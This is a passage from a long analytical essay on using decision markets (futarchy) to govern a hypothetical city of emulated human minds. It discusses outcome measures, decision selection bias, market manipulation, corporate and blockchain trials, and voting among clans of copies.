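Profit is the easier of the two to measure. A city could use the total value of its land, hardware and shares, much as a company uses its stock price. In a human city, that value would partly reflect residents' comfort, since people pay higher rents to live somewhere pleasant. But ems earn little more than the cost of their hardware, so they can spend very little on comfort. A policy that made a billion workers miserable might barely affect the city's value if they kept working and couldn't afford to leave.

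Long-term influence is harder to define. A clan might use its share of all em wealth at some distant date, but its share can rise only if other clans' shares fall. Suppose a policy would cut a clan's wealth from 10 to 9 and everyone else's from 990 to 800. The clan's share would rise from 1 per cent to 1.11 per cent, so its decision market would recommend the policy even though it makes everyone poorer. A city that used its share of all cities' wealth would have the same problem.

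A year would also count as long-term in an economy that doubles every month, because twelve doublings are about as much growth as a human economy gets in two or three centuries. If capital earned similar returns, a promise of 4,096 credits in a year would be worth about 1 credit today. Traders would have to bet with shares in a fund that grows with the economy, because otherwise they would lose far more by waiting than they could gain from a good forecast.

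A voted measure of welfare could protect workers whose comfort has no market value. But somebody has to decide how many votes a million copies of one person get, and whoever controls those votes controls the aim of every later policy. Merkle (2016), in *DAOs, Democracy and Governance*, tries to avoid the vote on values altogether. Each citizen rates the past year from 0 to 1, and the average becomes that year's welfare, A. Traders then forecast a longer-term figure, D:

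Dₜ = 0.05 × Aₜ + 0.95 × Dₜ₊₁

The current year gets 5 per cent of the weight, the next 4.75 per cent, and so on, so the first twenty years together get about 64 per cent. To make D tradable, a bank sells a pair of bonds for 1 dollar, one paying D and the other paying 1 − D. Each year the bank exchanges a D bond for 0.05 × A in cash and a new bond worth 0.95 of the next year's D. Traders therefore get some of their money back each year, even though the forecast never ends.

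Merkle wants every citizen's judgement to count equally, and his citizens don't need to understand cooling or finance. Copying makes equal weighting a problem, because a clan with a tenth of the citizens could move the average rating by up to 0.1 by agreeing on what to report. Merkle suggests that a member might give half of their weight to each new member they adopt, which would stop a clan from gaining weight by copying. But he keeps counting people after they die, using a rating they chose beforehand for their death. He expects most people to choose a number close to 0. If an em gave half its weight to a spur every morning and the spur ended every evening, after ten days less than a thousandth of the original weight would belong to anyone alive. Ems might choose a much higher number for their spurs, though, if Hanson is right that they wouldn't regard a spur's end as a death.

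Merkle would admit new members only if traders expect existing members to benefit, which could also stop the em population from growing. More copies mean lower wages, so existing workers might well rate their years lower if the city admitted them. A city that used Merkle's measure might therefore restrict copying and grow more slowly than a city run for profit. This seems a good reason to expect for-profit cities to win wherever competition between cities is strong, though it doesn't show that profit is the better aim.

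### When conditional prices mislead

Comparing conditional prices can mislead even when the outcome measure is perfect. Suppose a city will be worth 120 in a boom and 80 in a slump, each equally likely, and a new policy would lower its value by 5 in either case. Only the ruler knows which is coming, but traders know that the ruler will adopt the policy only in a boom. The correct price for the city is therefore 120 − 5 = 115 if the ruler adopts the policy and 80 if the ruler rejects it. The difference suggests that the policy adds 35, although it actually subtracts 5.

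The traders' price conditional on adoption correctly estimates E[W | adopt], the average value W of the city in cases where the ruler adopts the policy. Choosing between the policies requires E[W | do(adopt)], the average value if the city adopted the policy regardless of what the ruler knows. That value is 95, compared with 100 for rejecting the policy.

The ruler's choice need not follow the economy nearly so closely for the policy to look good. Let a be the chance that the ruler adopts the policy in a boom, and 1 − a the chance in a slump. The difference between the two prices is then:

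(80 + 40a − 5) − (120 − 40a) = 80a − 45

It is positive whenever a is above 56.25 per cent. The policy can look good just because the ruler is slightly more likely to adopt it in good times.

Hanson calls this problem decision selection bias and has discussed it since 1999. His usual example is a company deciding whether to dismiss its chief executive. *Decision Selection Bias* describes a case in which the traders' information favours dismissal but the conditional prices favour keeping the executive, because the board will act on facts that traders can't see. Hanson designed that case to be as bad as possible and thinks the problem is rare overall. The city example suggests that it may be common wherever a policy's effect is small compared with economic fluctuations and the ruler knows something that traders don't.

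His main answer is to remove the ruler's advantage. The city can base the decision on the prices alone, or let officials trade on what they know. It should also announce exactly when it will decide, so that traders needn't worry about information arriving later.

### The argument between dynomight and Hanson

dynomight, in *Futarchy's fundamental flaw*, a blog post from June 2025, argues that letting the prices decide is not enough. In the main example, coin A lands heads 60 per cent of the time. Coin B is a trick coin that always lands the same way, and there is a 59 per cent chance that it always lands heads. People trade contracts on both coins for a week. The organiser then flips whichever coin has the higher price, pays 1 dollar for heads, and refunds every trade on the other coin.

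Coin A is the better choice, but a trader should pay more for B. If somebody discovers during the week that B always lands heads, its price will rise, the organiser will flip it, and the contract will pay. If they discover that it always lands tails, its price will fall and the trader will get a refund. *Manifold becomes a battleground for a long-standing debate* describes how Bolton Bailey ran this market on Manifold, a forecasting site, and promised to reveal B's nature a day before the close. B's price soon rose to about 90 cents.

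dynomight also gives a proof that no change to the payment formula can fix this, as long as the organiser refunds trades when the final price is too low. Two traders may agree about everything that happens when a contract counts, and disagree about what an option would do in the cases where it doesn't. Every payment formula gives them the same expected profit, so they will pay the same price, even though they disagree about the option's overall effect.

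A commenter replied that bidders are no longer tempted to overpay when their own bids might cause the organiser to flip the coin. If everyone pays 90 cents for B and nobody learns anything new, the organiser flips B and the buyers lose 31 cents on average. This is a good answer when no more information is coming, but in Bailey's market everyone knew that more was coming.

In *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, Hanson accepts that the coin prices are badly biased and attributes the bias to information that arrives after traders set a price but before somebody decides. If no information can arrive in that interval, the bias goes away. In Bailey's market it was gone by the close, since everyone knew B's nature by then.

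So dynomight proposed a version where the bias lasts to the end. Each day the organiser draws a number from 1 to 30. A 1 ends trading at once, a 2 reveals the nature of coin B, and any other number changes nothing. The end of trading and the news about B are therefore equally likely to come first. The fair price x of a contract on B, before either happens, satisfies:

x = ½ × 0.59 + ½ × (0.59 × 1 + 0.41 × x)

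The last term is the refund if B turns out to be tails. The solution is about 0.74, so the organiser will flip B if trading ends before the news. The harm is small here, since B's 59 per cent chance of heads is almost as good as A's 60. But by the same calculation, B's price would exceed A's whenever B had more than about a 43 per cent chance of being heads. A city using this rule could choose an option that works about 43 per cent of the time over one that works 60 per cent of the time.

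Hanson would fix this by dividing the choice into steps. Just before each time the city might decide, it would open a market with three options: A now, B now, or wait. A contract on "B now" pays only if the city picks B at that moment, before anyone learns more, so its fair price is 59 cents. This solves the coin problem but requires a new market every time the city might act.

The newsletter about Bailey's market compares the flaw to gerrymandering, a real defect of republics that careful design can limit. It points out that the example needs precisely known odds and a scheduled revelation, which real policies rarely have. That is fair, but governments constantly learn things between discussing a policy and carrying it out. Dynomight is right on the narrower question of what conditional prices measure, and Hanson is right that the worst cases have a practical remedy, provided the city can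 decide at the moment it reads the prices.

### Why honest forecasts need some random decisions

A trader may have reason to lie even if no new information is coming and the decision depends only on prices. Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm showed in 2010 that when the decision maker always picks the option with the best forecast, no scoring rule can make honest forecasting every trader's best strategy.

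*Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) gives an example in which a company chooses between a solar project and a wind project. The market currently forecasts a 2/3 chance that solar will make a profit and a 2/5 chance that wind will. The last trader knows that solar's real chance is only 1/3 and agrees with the forecast for wind. If she reports this honestly, the company will choose wind and she will earn nothing, because her trade on solar is void and she did not improve the forecast for wind.

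But she can correct the solar forecast to 1/3 and also claim that wind has no chance. The company then chooses solar, so nobody tests her claim about wind, and the market pays her for improving the solar forecast. Her expected reward under the scoring rule in the example is 2/9, while the company ends up with a 1/3 chance of profit instead of 2/5.

Chen and colleagues prove that honesty is strictly best in such a market only if every option has some chance of selection. The market must also divide the usual payment by the probability of selecting the chosen option, so that unlikely options pay more. Suppose the company picks the option with the better forecast 99 per cent of the time and the other one 1 per cent of the time. An honest trader still expects 2/9 for her work on solar, because she has a 1 per cent chance of getting a hundred times the usual payment. If she lies about wind, she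 expects to lose 0.32, more than the 2/9 she expects from solar. *Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021) adds that traders don't need to know the exact probabilities if they trust that none is zero.

The drawback is that the company must sometimes choose an option it believes is worse. It can make this as rare as it likes, but *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) notes that very small probabilities lead to highly variable rewards and large worst-case losses. With the earlier subsidy of 693 credits, a 1 per cent chance of selection raises the greatest possible loss to 69,300 credits. *Implementing Securities Based Decision Markets with Stochastic Decision Rules* (Wang, 2020) describes insurance that would pass this risk to a third party.

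Two other methods avoid random choices. Chen and colleagues show that a decision maker can pay a single expert in a way that makes it most profitable to recommend the option the decision maker would most want. In an em city, this would give one clan the job of advising the ruler. *Eliciting Social Knowledge for Creditworthiness Assessment* (2021) finds that honesty can be strictly best if everyone reports at the same time, without seeing the other reports, because nobody can then be sure which option a lie would bring about. The method depends on technical conditions, and it gives up the open market in which traders learn from each other's prices.

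The theorem also assumes that traders don't care which option wins. Clans with hardware next to the cooling main would care, and might accept trading losses to get the decision they want.

### Using randomness to measure causes

Random decisions also solve the problem of the ruler who adopts policies only in booms. If a coin flip decides, adoption is unrelated to the state of the economy, and the prices become 95 and 100. The city can limit the harm from random decisions by letting the coin decide only occasionally.

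*Decision Selection Bias* suggests that a futarchy should randomly reject about 5 per cent of the changes it would otherwise accept. This does less harm than randomly adopting bad proposals. If an average accepted project is worth 4, the city loses 0.2 per project. A reader objected that the contracts would have to depend on the random rejection, and the boom example supports this objection. When 5 per cent of the ruler's adoptions are randomly rejected, the price conditional on rejection rises only from 80 to about 82, so the policy still appears to add 33. But a separate contract on "accepted, then randomly rejected" would sell for 120. The contract on "accepted and carried out" sells for 115, so comparing the two gives the correct loss of 5.

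*No, futarchy doesn't have this EDT flaw* describes a scheme in which the decision maker cancels all trades 99.9 per cent of the time and can then use the prices in any way. In the remaining 0.1 per cent of cases, a random draw picks the option and the trades count. Because trades count only after a random choice, the prices measure the effects of each option. EDT stands for evidential decision theory, under which people should choose the act that would be the best news.

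Traders would need a thousand times the usual reward to make up for the cancellations. The post argues that this is cheap, because an insurer could charge about $10,010 to provide a $10 million subsidy that has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being paid. Commenters replied that traders' money would still be tied up for almost nothing, and that anyone trying to distort prices would rarely have to pay for it. One suggested running a thousand markets together and settling just one at random, so the same money could back bets in all of them. Dynomight's *Prediction market does not imply causation* had already made a similar proposal in 2022, which was to collect many possible experiments, let people bet on all of them, and carry out a random few.

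### Which repairs would be easier for ems?

Ems have a good way to bring a ruler's private knowledge into market prices. The ruler's spur could enter a safe with spurs from several clans and show them the evidence about the economy. Each clan's spur would then return one bit, telling its original to raise or lower its forecasts. In a boom, the prices would move to about 115 with the policy and 120 without it. In a slump, they would move to about 75 and 80, so the price with the policy would be 5 lower either way. The prices would reveal whether a boom was coming, but the details of the evidence would stay secret. The method fails if the ruler keeps some of the evidence out of the safe.

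Simultaneous reports would also be easier to arrange. A city could isolate a thousand spurs, collect their forecasts and let them end before any learned what the others had said. But the method works only if each forecaster is uncertain about the others' answers, and copies of the same person can guess each other's answers fairly well, so the city would need spurs from many clans.

Ems would find it harder than humans to make the decision at the moment they read the prices. *Decision Selection Bias* recommends using prices from a short, known period. In one minute, a kilo-em lives through almost 17 hours and could learn a great deal. To give kilo-ems only one subjective minute, the city would have to use a window of 60 milliseconds. Traders in a city 5,000 kilometres away could then respond about once, while the fastest local ems, at a million times human speed, would still have almost 17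 subjective hours. A computer could read the prices and open a valve immediately, but a cooling main takes much longer to build, and officials can abandon it halfway if they learn something new. Traders would expect this and adjust their prices.

Tying up money would also cost far more. If capital doubles every month, a trader who sets aside 100 credits for a day gives up about 2.3 credits. If the trade has a one-in-a-thousand chance of counting, she would need to make 2,300 credits when it does count to break even. The repair is reasonable only if the same 100 credits can back a thousand markets at once, or if she can bet with assets that keep growing while she waits.

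Ems have their greatest advantage in experiments on small groups. An employer can test a new work schedule by copying a team, giving one copy the new schedule and the other the old one, and comparing the results. Because the two teams start with identical members, an employer could learn more from a few pairs than from a large human trial. A decision market could help choose which experiments to run. But the city can't copy itself to test a cooling main, so it must still rely on forecasts for decisions that affect everyone.

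## Manipulation of decision markets and evidence from trials

A clan that cares which option wins may be willing to lose money in the market to get its way. Suppose routing the cooling main past one rich clan's hardware would leave the city worth 97 instead of 100, but would gain the clan 5,000 credits. The city builds if the "build" price is at least 1 point above the "don't build" price, so the clan has to raise the difference from −3 to +1. It could distort the prices by trading. It could also act to change the outcome it has bet on, or corrupt the official who measures that outcome.

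### Trading to move the price

If the contracts cover 90 to 110 points, each point is worth 0.05 credits. A "high" contract in the "build" market is worth 0.35, but the clan needs its price to reach 0.55. To hold the price there, the clan must buy from everyone who will sell at 0.55, losing an average of 0.20 per contract. Sellers must set aside 0.45 per contract in case the city reaches 110. For every 1,000 credits that opponents commit, the clan must therefore buy about 2,222 contracts for 1,222 credits, and it expects to lose 444. Manipulation is profitable if opponents commit less than about 11,250 credits.

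A cheaper method is for the clan to leave the "build" market alone and sell "high" contracts in the "don't build" market until their price falls from 0.50 to 0.30, equivalent to 96 points. If this works, the city builds the main, cancels every "don't build" trade and gives the clan its money back. The clan needs more cash, about 2,333 credits for every 1,000 its opponents bet, but it loses money only if the attempt fails. Its honest opponents earn nothing unless they have enough money to reverse the decision.

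Random decisions would make the clan lose money on its manipulation. If the city rejects the main at random 1 per cent of the time, and multiplies payments by 100 when it does, the clan expects to lose about 667 credits for every 1,000 it bets against rejection, even if it wins the decision.

Averaging prices over time also helps, because the clan then has to keep the price wrong for the whole period. MetaDAO, a platform that runs decision markets for blockchain projects, does this. Blockworks' *Understanding futarchy on Solana* describes a rule that compares average prices and requires a 3 per cent difference. But the remedy for decision selection bias was to read prices in a very short window, which is also the cheapest to manipulate, so an em city would have to accept more selection bias to get less manipulation, or the reverse.

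K&L Gates' *2026 Mid Year Prediction Market Report* (2026) describes reported attempts by human traders to use market prices to shape expectations about elections, wars and climate events. Those traders need observers to believe the price, but a clan in a futarchy doesn't, because the city acts on the price automatically.

### Who corrects a false price?

Hanson argues that a manipulator attracts the traders who will defeat it. *A manipulator can aid prediction market accuracy* (Hanson and Oprea, 2009) starts from a standard model by the economist Albert Kyle, in which informed traders profit from people who trade for other reasons. It adds a manipulator who wants the price near some target. If other traders are uncertain about the target, they allow for its average value, so that average has no effect on the price. The part they can't predict acts like random trading, which gives informed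 traders more to gain. More people then find it worthwhile to become informed, and average accuracy can rise.

In Kyle's model, if N competing traders know the true value, each expects to earn:

profit = σᵥσᵤ / (√N × (N + 1))

Here σᵥ is the standard deviation of the value and σᵤ is that of uninformed trading. The price leaves a fraction 1/(N + 1) of the original variance unresolved. Suppose σᵥσᵤ is 20 and an investigation costs 3.5. Two traders will investigate and earn 4.7 each before costs, leaving one third of the variance. A third trader would reduce each one's earnings to 2.9, which is less than the cost. If an unpredictable manipulator doubles σᵤ, four traders will investigate, and only one fifth of the variance will remain.

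The argument works only if N can grow, and in Hanson's city it may not. Different jobs suit different clans, so most cooling engineers might be copies of one woman. If those copies share what they know and trade for their common benefit, they count as one trader in the formula. N then stays at 1, and half the variance remains however large the reward. If their clan is also the manipulator, there may be nobody else to correct the price.

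Safes could help by letting other clans send spurs to examine the engineering evidence. But those spurs would need enough training to judge it, and a clan that makes few engineers has little reason to pay for that training.

Kyle's model also puts no limit on anyone's capital. Suppose the clans' errors are independent and of the same size, and each clan's influence on the price is proportional to its share of capital, wᵢ. The price is then as accurate as the average forecast of 1/Σwᵢ² equally rich clans. With a thousand equal clans, this number is a thousand. If one clan holds half the capital and the other 999 share the rest equally, it is about four.

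Extra copies within a clan add little to the accuracy of a forecast. If n copies make errors with correlation ρ, their average is as good as that of n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent forecasters. With a correlation of 0.5, a million copies are only about as good as two independent forecasters. Some correlation also arises among humans who work together. Cowgill, Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2008), in *Using Prediction Markets to Track Information Flows*, found strong correlations between the trades of Google employees who sat within a few feet of one another.

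Banning insiders would make matters worse in one respect. *Kalshi and Polymarket are racing to ban insider trading* (Roytburg 2026) reports that Hanson called insider trading the whole point when the two betting exchanges were moving to ban it. He is right that a forecast needs informed traders. But the clan that knows most about a cooling main is probably the one that would build it or live next to it, so the best-informed trader may also have the strongest motive to lie.

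### Experiments on manipulated prices

In 2006, Hanson, Ryan Oprea and David Porter tested manipulation in laboratory markets. The asset had one of three values, and each trader learned one value that the asset did not have, so the group had enough information to find the true value. In some sessions, half the traders also earned more if the price was high. These traders made higher offers, but the others adjusted the prices at which they would trade, and the market was no less accurate than without manipulators.

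This result is encouraging, but it comes from a contest between two groups of equal size. The basic design, which Charles Plott and Shyam Sunder introduced in 1988, is also less reliable than it once seemed. *When Do Security Markets Aggregate Dispersed Information? (2020)* describes a larger replication that mostly failed to reproduce the original results, although a modified version combined the traders' information well.

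Other laboratory results are less favourable to Hanson. *Affecting Policy by Manipulating Prediction Markets* (Deck, Lin and Porter, 2011) presents evidence against the claim that these markets withstand manipulation. *Corporate Prediction Markets* (Cowgill and Zitzewitz, 2013) cites an experiment by Jian and Sami in which the effect of manipulators depended on how closely the traders' information was correlated. This is worrying for a city of copies, whose information may be closely correlated.

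Suspicion of manipulation can also do harm, even when no one manipulates the market. Choo, Kaplan and Zultan (2021), in *Manipulation and (mis)trust in prediction markets*, asked people to act as managers who could use market prices to choose a policy. Suspicion led them to trust prices too little and choose worse policies. A futarchy prevents this by requiring the city to follow the price, but suspicious citizens might refuse to accept that requirement.

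The largest field test is Rasooly and Rozzi's *How manipulable are prediction markets?* (2025). Between December 2023 and April 2024, they selected 817 markets on Manifold, where users bet with a currency that they could, at the time, convert only into donations to charity. They randomly assigned each market to have its price raised by 5 percentage points, lowered by 5, or left alone. The average price gap between the raised and lowered markets started at about 10 points and shrank to 7.5 after a week, 6.9 after 30 days and 5.6 after 60 days.

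Some markets recovered better than others. Within a week, the gap closed by 33 per cent in markets with more traders than the median and by 17 per cent in those with fewer. It closed by 47 per cent if the forecasting site Metaculus had the same question and by 23 per cent otherwise, although this difference was only weakly significant. An outside forecast presumably gives traders a reason to doubt the price.

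The small size of the bets explains much of the persistence. Hanson's argument requires a reward for correcting the price, and these bets offered very little. Rasooly and Rozzi excluded any market that would have cost more than about two dollars to move. A trader who fully reversed the largest push in a market near 50 per cent would have expected to make about ten cents. A follow-up in 110 markets, with a currency that users could exchange for dollars, also found lasting effects, but the average bet was only $15.72.

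Their theoretical model gives a more general reason for concern. Traders revise their beliefs like this:

new belief = λ × price + (1 − λ) × old belief

In simulations with eleven traders and λ = 0, after an outsider raised the price by 5 points, it fell back only about 40 per cent of the way because the traders, though they disagreed with the new price, were risk-averse and had limited money. With λ = 1, it didn't fall back at all. An em might have a high λ if she assumed that a copy of herself had moved the price for a good reason.

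Kilo-ems could do 60 days of human trading in about 86 minutes, so the experiment probably overstates how long a small mistake would go uncorrected in an em market. It provides much less evidence about a clan that keeps buying.

### Changing the outcome

A clan can also bet on a result and then bring it about. Suppose the city builds the main, and a clan that owns 10 per cent of the city has bet that the city will do badly. If V is the city's total value, a fall of one point costs the clan 0.001V on its property but earns it 0.05 credits on every "low" contract. Sabotage is therefore profitable only if the clan holds more than 0.02V contracts, which would cost 0.01V at a price of 0.50. The clan must bet about 1 per cent of the city's value, even before allowing for the cost and danger of sabotage.

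A clan that owned only 0.1 per cent of the city would need a bet one hundredth as large. Wealth is a partial defence because a rich owner loses more when the city is damaged, but this defence is weaker if a clan can direct the damage at its rivals' hardware.

The city could limit the size of bets to make sabotage less profitable, but the market would then hold less money, which would make its prices easier to manipulate. To enforce the limit, the city would have to treat each clan as one party, as in the auctions, and find bets that a clan placed through friends, perhaps by sending police spurs to search financial records.

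Threats are harder to deal with because they require no bet. A clan that runs the power supply could hint that repairs will be slow if the city builds the main. Traders would lower their "build" forecasts, the city would reject the main, and the clan would never have to carry out its threat. The prices would be accurate, so nobody could profit by correcting them.

The remedies lie outside the market. Courts can punish the clan, or a second supplier can replace it. These remedies fail when the clan has no substitute, which is quite likely if a few clans dominate each trade. Random decisions would occasionally test the clan's threat, but a clan that expects to deal with the city for generations might carry out the threat at a loss to make later threats credible.

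### Corrupting the measurement

A clan has more reason to falsify a measurement than to commit sabotage, because it can win its bet without damaging anything it owns. Misreporting the result by one point is worth 500 credits on 10,000 contracts, and the clan can offer the official any part of that as a bribe. If traders expect the official to report a good result whenever the city builds, they will bid up the "build" price immediately, so the prospect of a false report next month can change today's decision.

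Human markets already have this problem. *Prediction markets can work without money on the line* (Servan-Schreiber, 2026) lists manipulated temperature readings and threats to journalists among recent scandals around Kalshi and Polymarket. When payouts depend on a thermometer reading or a news report, bettors have a reason to tamper with it or threaten the people responsible for it, even if those people have no interest in betting.

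One defence is to appoint five inspectors and use the median of their reports, so that a clan has to corrupt three. The city should choose inspectors from clans with opposing interests rather than use five copies of one trusted inspector. A bribe that works on one copy would probably work on the rest, and a clan that had stolen an old copy could practise on it. The city could also ask spurs to make the measurements and end soon afterwards. A spur would have no time to enjoy a bribe, although its clan might still benefit. The defence fails if the inspectors' clans are allies or if the inspectors all rely on the same inaccurate instruments.

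Hanson prefers outcome measures that are simple, agreed on and hard to sabotage. His examples in *Futarchy Futurism* are a company's public stock price and the price of a blockchain project's coin. Using a market price means no official has to judge the outcome, but a clan can still buy shares to raise the price while the city is measuring it. This costs far more in a busy market for shares in a giant city than in the market for a minor coin.

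### Forecasting markets inside firms

Companies have tried forecasting markets for decades. Their markets usually forecast sales or deadlines and leave the decision to managers, but the problems are similar to those of a decision market. There are few traders, much of the information is secret, and some people care about the answer. Cowgill and Zitzewitz studied three of the largest:

| Firm | Who could trade | Reward | Trades per participant | Accuracy |
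|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | All employees | Raffle with $10,000 in prizes each quarter | 48 | Too optimistic at first, but improved |
| Ford | Staff with relevant expertise | Raffle for several $100 gift certificates | 10 | 25% lower squared error than the expert on weekly sales |
| Koch Industries | 58 invited employees, of whom 57 took part | Publicity for the best traders | 220 | Well calibrated from the start |

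The improvement at Ford was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.104). Another Ford market did poorly at forecasting whether new car features, such as a built-in vacuum cleaner, would appeal to focus groups. Features with mixed support among employees traded at substantial prices but almost never reached the required level of interest.

In Google's markets, members of a project and their friends made 10 per cent of trades and tended to be too optimistic, though they didn't systematically make or lose money. A larger group of experienced engineers at headquarters was less optimistic and earned more. This supports Hanson's argument, because people with relevant knowledge and no stake in the project offset the bias of those who had one. An em city might lack this second group if one clan supplies all the experts. Google's prizes came to only about $25 to $100 per active trader, so nobody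 had much reason to attempt serious manipulation.

At least one Google market changed a decision. The company had failed for six quarters to hire a senior executive, and employees bet heavily that it would fail again. In response, managers revised their plans and made the hire the following quarter.

If the forecasts were this good, why did firms give the markets up? Yagudin, Sempere and Lifland (2021), in *Prediction Markets in The Corporate Setting*, found that most companies used them only briefly. Hewlett-Packard seems to have stopped when its collaboration with academics ended, and Google stopped after the main advocates left. They list several possible causes:

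- The software was clumsy and took effort to maintain.
- Useful questions were hard to write, because they had to concern something that managers were unsure about, employees knew about and somebody could later check.
- Managers might not notice a real improvement. Even decisions that were 20 per cent better could look much the same as before.
- Accurate forecasts embarrassed people, for example by showing that a deadline was unrealistic.

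Yagudin and colleagues are much surer that firms abandoned the markets than of any of these reasons. Google's second attempt suggests that better participation alone isn't enough. The company started a new market, Gleangen, in 2020, and employees made plenty of forecasts. *The Death and Life of Prediction Markets at Google* (Schwartz, 2024) describes the difficulty of turning those forecasts into decisions.

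More money also doesn't guarantee better forecasts. Asterisk's *Are prediction markets good for anything* (2026) examined Kalshi and Polymarket, which now handle billions of dollars a month. Higher trading volume was associated with greater accuracy only in markets that lasted at least 90 days, about a quarter of the sample. One possible explanation it gives is that a few people place very large bets, so high volume may not mean many traders. A city where a few clans held most of the capital would have the same weakness.

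### Markets that make the decisions

MetaDAO comes closest to futarchy in practice. It uses the price of a project's token as the outcome measure. According to Pine Analytics' *MetaDAO Q4 2025 Quarterly Report*, the number of projects launched with this form of governance grew from two to eight in the last quarter of 2025. Trading on proposals rose from $205,000 to $3.6 million. In October a proposal to sell MetaDAO's own tokens passed in the market, and the sale raised $10 million.

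This shows that people will use a market to make decisions worth millions of dollars. It doesn't show that the decisions were good, because nobody knows what would have happened to the tokens otherwise. The eight projects' tokens were worth $219 million in total, including about $150 million for MetaDAO's own token. Their prices also depended on enthusiasm for the platform, which Pine Analytics thinks had begun to cool by the end of the quarter.

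Blockworks reports that six human administrators hold keys, and any three can cancel or remove proposals in some circumstances. This is a sensible precaution against successful manipulation, but it means traders don't have the final say. In an em city, a rich clan might find it easier to win over three key-holders than to outspend the other traders.

*Where are all the decision markets* argues that MetaDAO and a similar platform, Combinator, have too few informed traders. The people who understand a company's choice are mostly its employees and close advisers, and much of what they know is private. A trader who is right about a proposal can also lose money because the token falls for an unrelated reason. She can't offset this risk by trading in the other market, since only one of the two trades will count.

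The essay argues that the markets work better for sharing control, with an action going ahead only if traders approve it. That may be their most useful role for ems. Investors in a new city might care more about stopping its ruler from taking their money than about finding the best cooling main. The essay also suggests that AI forecasters could serve as the missing traders. Em spurs could too, if they came from enough different clans.

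Optimism, a blockchain network with its own governing bodies, ran a more controlled trial in 2025. A market and an expert council each chose five of the same 22 projects for grants of 100,000 tokens. The grants were meant to increase the value of assets that users deposited across a family of related networks. Optimism's *Futarchy v1 Preliminary Findings* reports that the two methods agreed on two projects, and that the market's choices attracted about $32.5 million more in deposits over 84 days than the council's.

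That result rests mainly on one project, Balancer & Beets. The market ranked it third and the council ranked it sixth, one point short of the top five. The market also chose the worst-performing project. A representative of the council complained that its members had received little more than a list of names, and suggested that random selection would have been a better comparison. Optimism replied that the council had been free to run its process as usual. The trial suggests that the market picked projects about as well as the council, but a difference between two sets of three projects is weak evidence either way.

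The trial's forecasts were far too high. The five chosen projects were expected to add about $239 million, but the actual increase was about $31 million by a commenter's estimate. Traders used play money, so they lost little by being too optimistic, and the projects had a reason to push their own forecasts up. A market can still rank options correctly if every forecast is too high by the same amount. But when a futarchy compares a policy with doing nothing, an error of that size would lead it to approve almost any policy, whether or not the benefit was real.

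Optimism also removed 4,122 suspected bots, which left 430 forecasters. New accounts received free play tokens, so each false identity brought more tokens to bet. This problem would mostly disappear with real money, because a clan's influence over a price depends on how much it spends, and dividing its money among a thousand copies doesn't increase the total. False names would still help it evade limits on bets.

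The scoring also went wrong because of an ordinary mistake, without any manipulation. A script read a profit of 790 per cent as 7.9 instead of 790, and Optimism's *Announcing Forecaster Rewards* (2025) corrected the rankings and rewards. One participant had already complained about a reported loss of 46 per cent that made no sense to him.

### Would an em city adopt them?

Hanson posted the idea of decision markets in April 1996. In *My Best Idea* (2026), he writes that he has struggled to find organisations willing to try them because decisions inside organisations are usually political. Some trials have now begun, but learning the system is another obstacle. In Blockworks' *Futarchy needs 'one great success' to become Solana's go-to governance model*, MetaDAO's founder admitted to underestimating this difficulty.

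*Futarchy Futurism* predicts that adoption will come first in organizations that make large decisions, have powerful owners who want results, and can use a simple outcome measure such as a share price. A for-profit em city fits this description well. The stakes of its decisions would be enormous compared with the cost of a few thousand spurs, and its owners would face competition from other cities. Ems would also have less trouble than humans in learning the rules, because a clan could train one member and copy her.

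Two of Hanson's other conditions are harder to meet. The first is that many people should be able to trade on what they know without revealing who they are, since an organisation may punish them. An em city would want to identify every trader's clan to limit that clan's bets. It might do this inside a safe that releases only one bit, indicating whether a trade is within the clan's limit. But if only one clan has the relevant information, a sudden price movement would reveal its identity anyway.

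The second condition concerns current decision-makers, who Hanson thinks will resist most when deciding is a large part of their power and prestige. He recalls that earlier forecasting markets did best at replacing focus groups and choosing new projects, where managers had few strong opinions to defend. He also suggests that futarchy is better at stopping a few big mistakes than at preventing slow decline through many small decisions. A ruler who disliked the market could exploit this by splitting a bad project into pieces too small for anyone to bring to the market.

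Ems could probably investigate a policy more cheaply, and correct a small pricing error more quickly, than the human trials suggest. Capital and expertise were also far less concentrated in the trials than Hanson expects them to be among clans. The results are reasonable grounds for trusting an em market on a decision that many clans understand and no clan badly needs to win. For a decision about the city centre, where a dominant clan could gain a great deal, the market would need rivals with enough money to oppose that clan and enough independence to refuse a share of the gains.

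## Voting and coalitions among clans of copies

A rival clan joins a coalition when it accepts a share of the gains. Hanson thinks shifting coalitions of clans may dominate the politics of both firms and cities, and that the resulting lobbying and constant change would do a lot of harm. The harm depends mainly on how the city counts votes and how much a majority can take from everyone else.

### Why clans act as units

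A spur could steal a trade secret in the morning and end that evening, leaving nobody for a court to punish. A regular em could borrow money for hardware, fail at its job and end too. Courts and lenders would therefore want to deal with something that outlasts any single copy, most obviously the clan. Hanson adds in the *Introduction* to his book that clans, which are liable for their members, would regulate them to protect the clan's reputation.

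Reputation probably matters more than the fines. If one copy commits fraud, employers learn something about a million others with the same brain and nearly the same past. The clan therefore has good reason to watch its members closely, and leaders who can watch and discipline a million copies can also tell them how to vote.

Hanson thinks the em world selects for personalities that are good at governing copies of themselves. A brilliant engineer who loves giving orders and hates taking them would found a poor clan, because her copies would have to do both. Clans may also coach their members through voices in their heads, using statistics on how similar copies fared. If 40,000 copies of an em have already tried a kind of job, the clan can tell the next one how many regretted it. Members who rely on this advice at work might easily come to rely on it in politics. A clan could also govern itself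 by decision markets, as a city might, but copies who make the same mistakes would be bad at correcting each other.

Clans would still have divisions. Retired copies who run very slowly mostly need a stable city, while working copies may want cheaper space near the centre. Hanson lists clan fragmentation as a variation on his main scenario. He also expects most ems to take their clan for granted and put their energy into their team. He thinks clans bond better if their members avoid meeting each other.

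Teams typically bring together ems from different clans, and employers copy whole teams. If a team with one John and one Mary succeeds, the city may soon contain 100,000 such teams, and therefore 100,000 friendships between Johns and Marys. These ties would make some clans natural allies. They might also make a John reluctant to vote for a measure that would ruin the Mary on his team.

### How should copies vote?

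Suppose clan X runs 1,000 copies at human speed, and clan Y runs one copy at 1,000 times human speed. Since cost is roughly proportional to speed, the two clans spend about the same on hardware. If every em has one vote, X outvotes Y by 1,000 to 1.

Y could retaliate by replacing its one fast em with a billion copies that each run a million times slower than a human. Each copy would experience polling day as less than a tenth of a second, too short to read a ballot, but together they would outvote X by a million to one.

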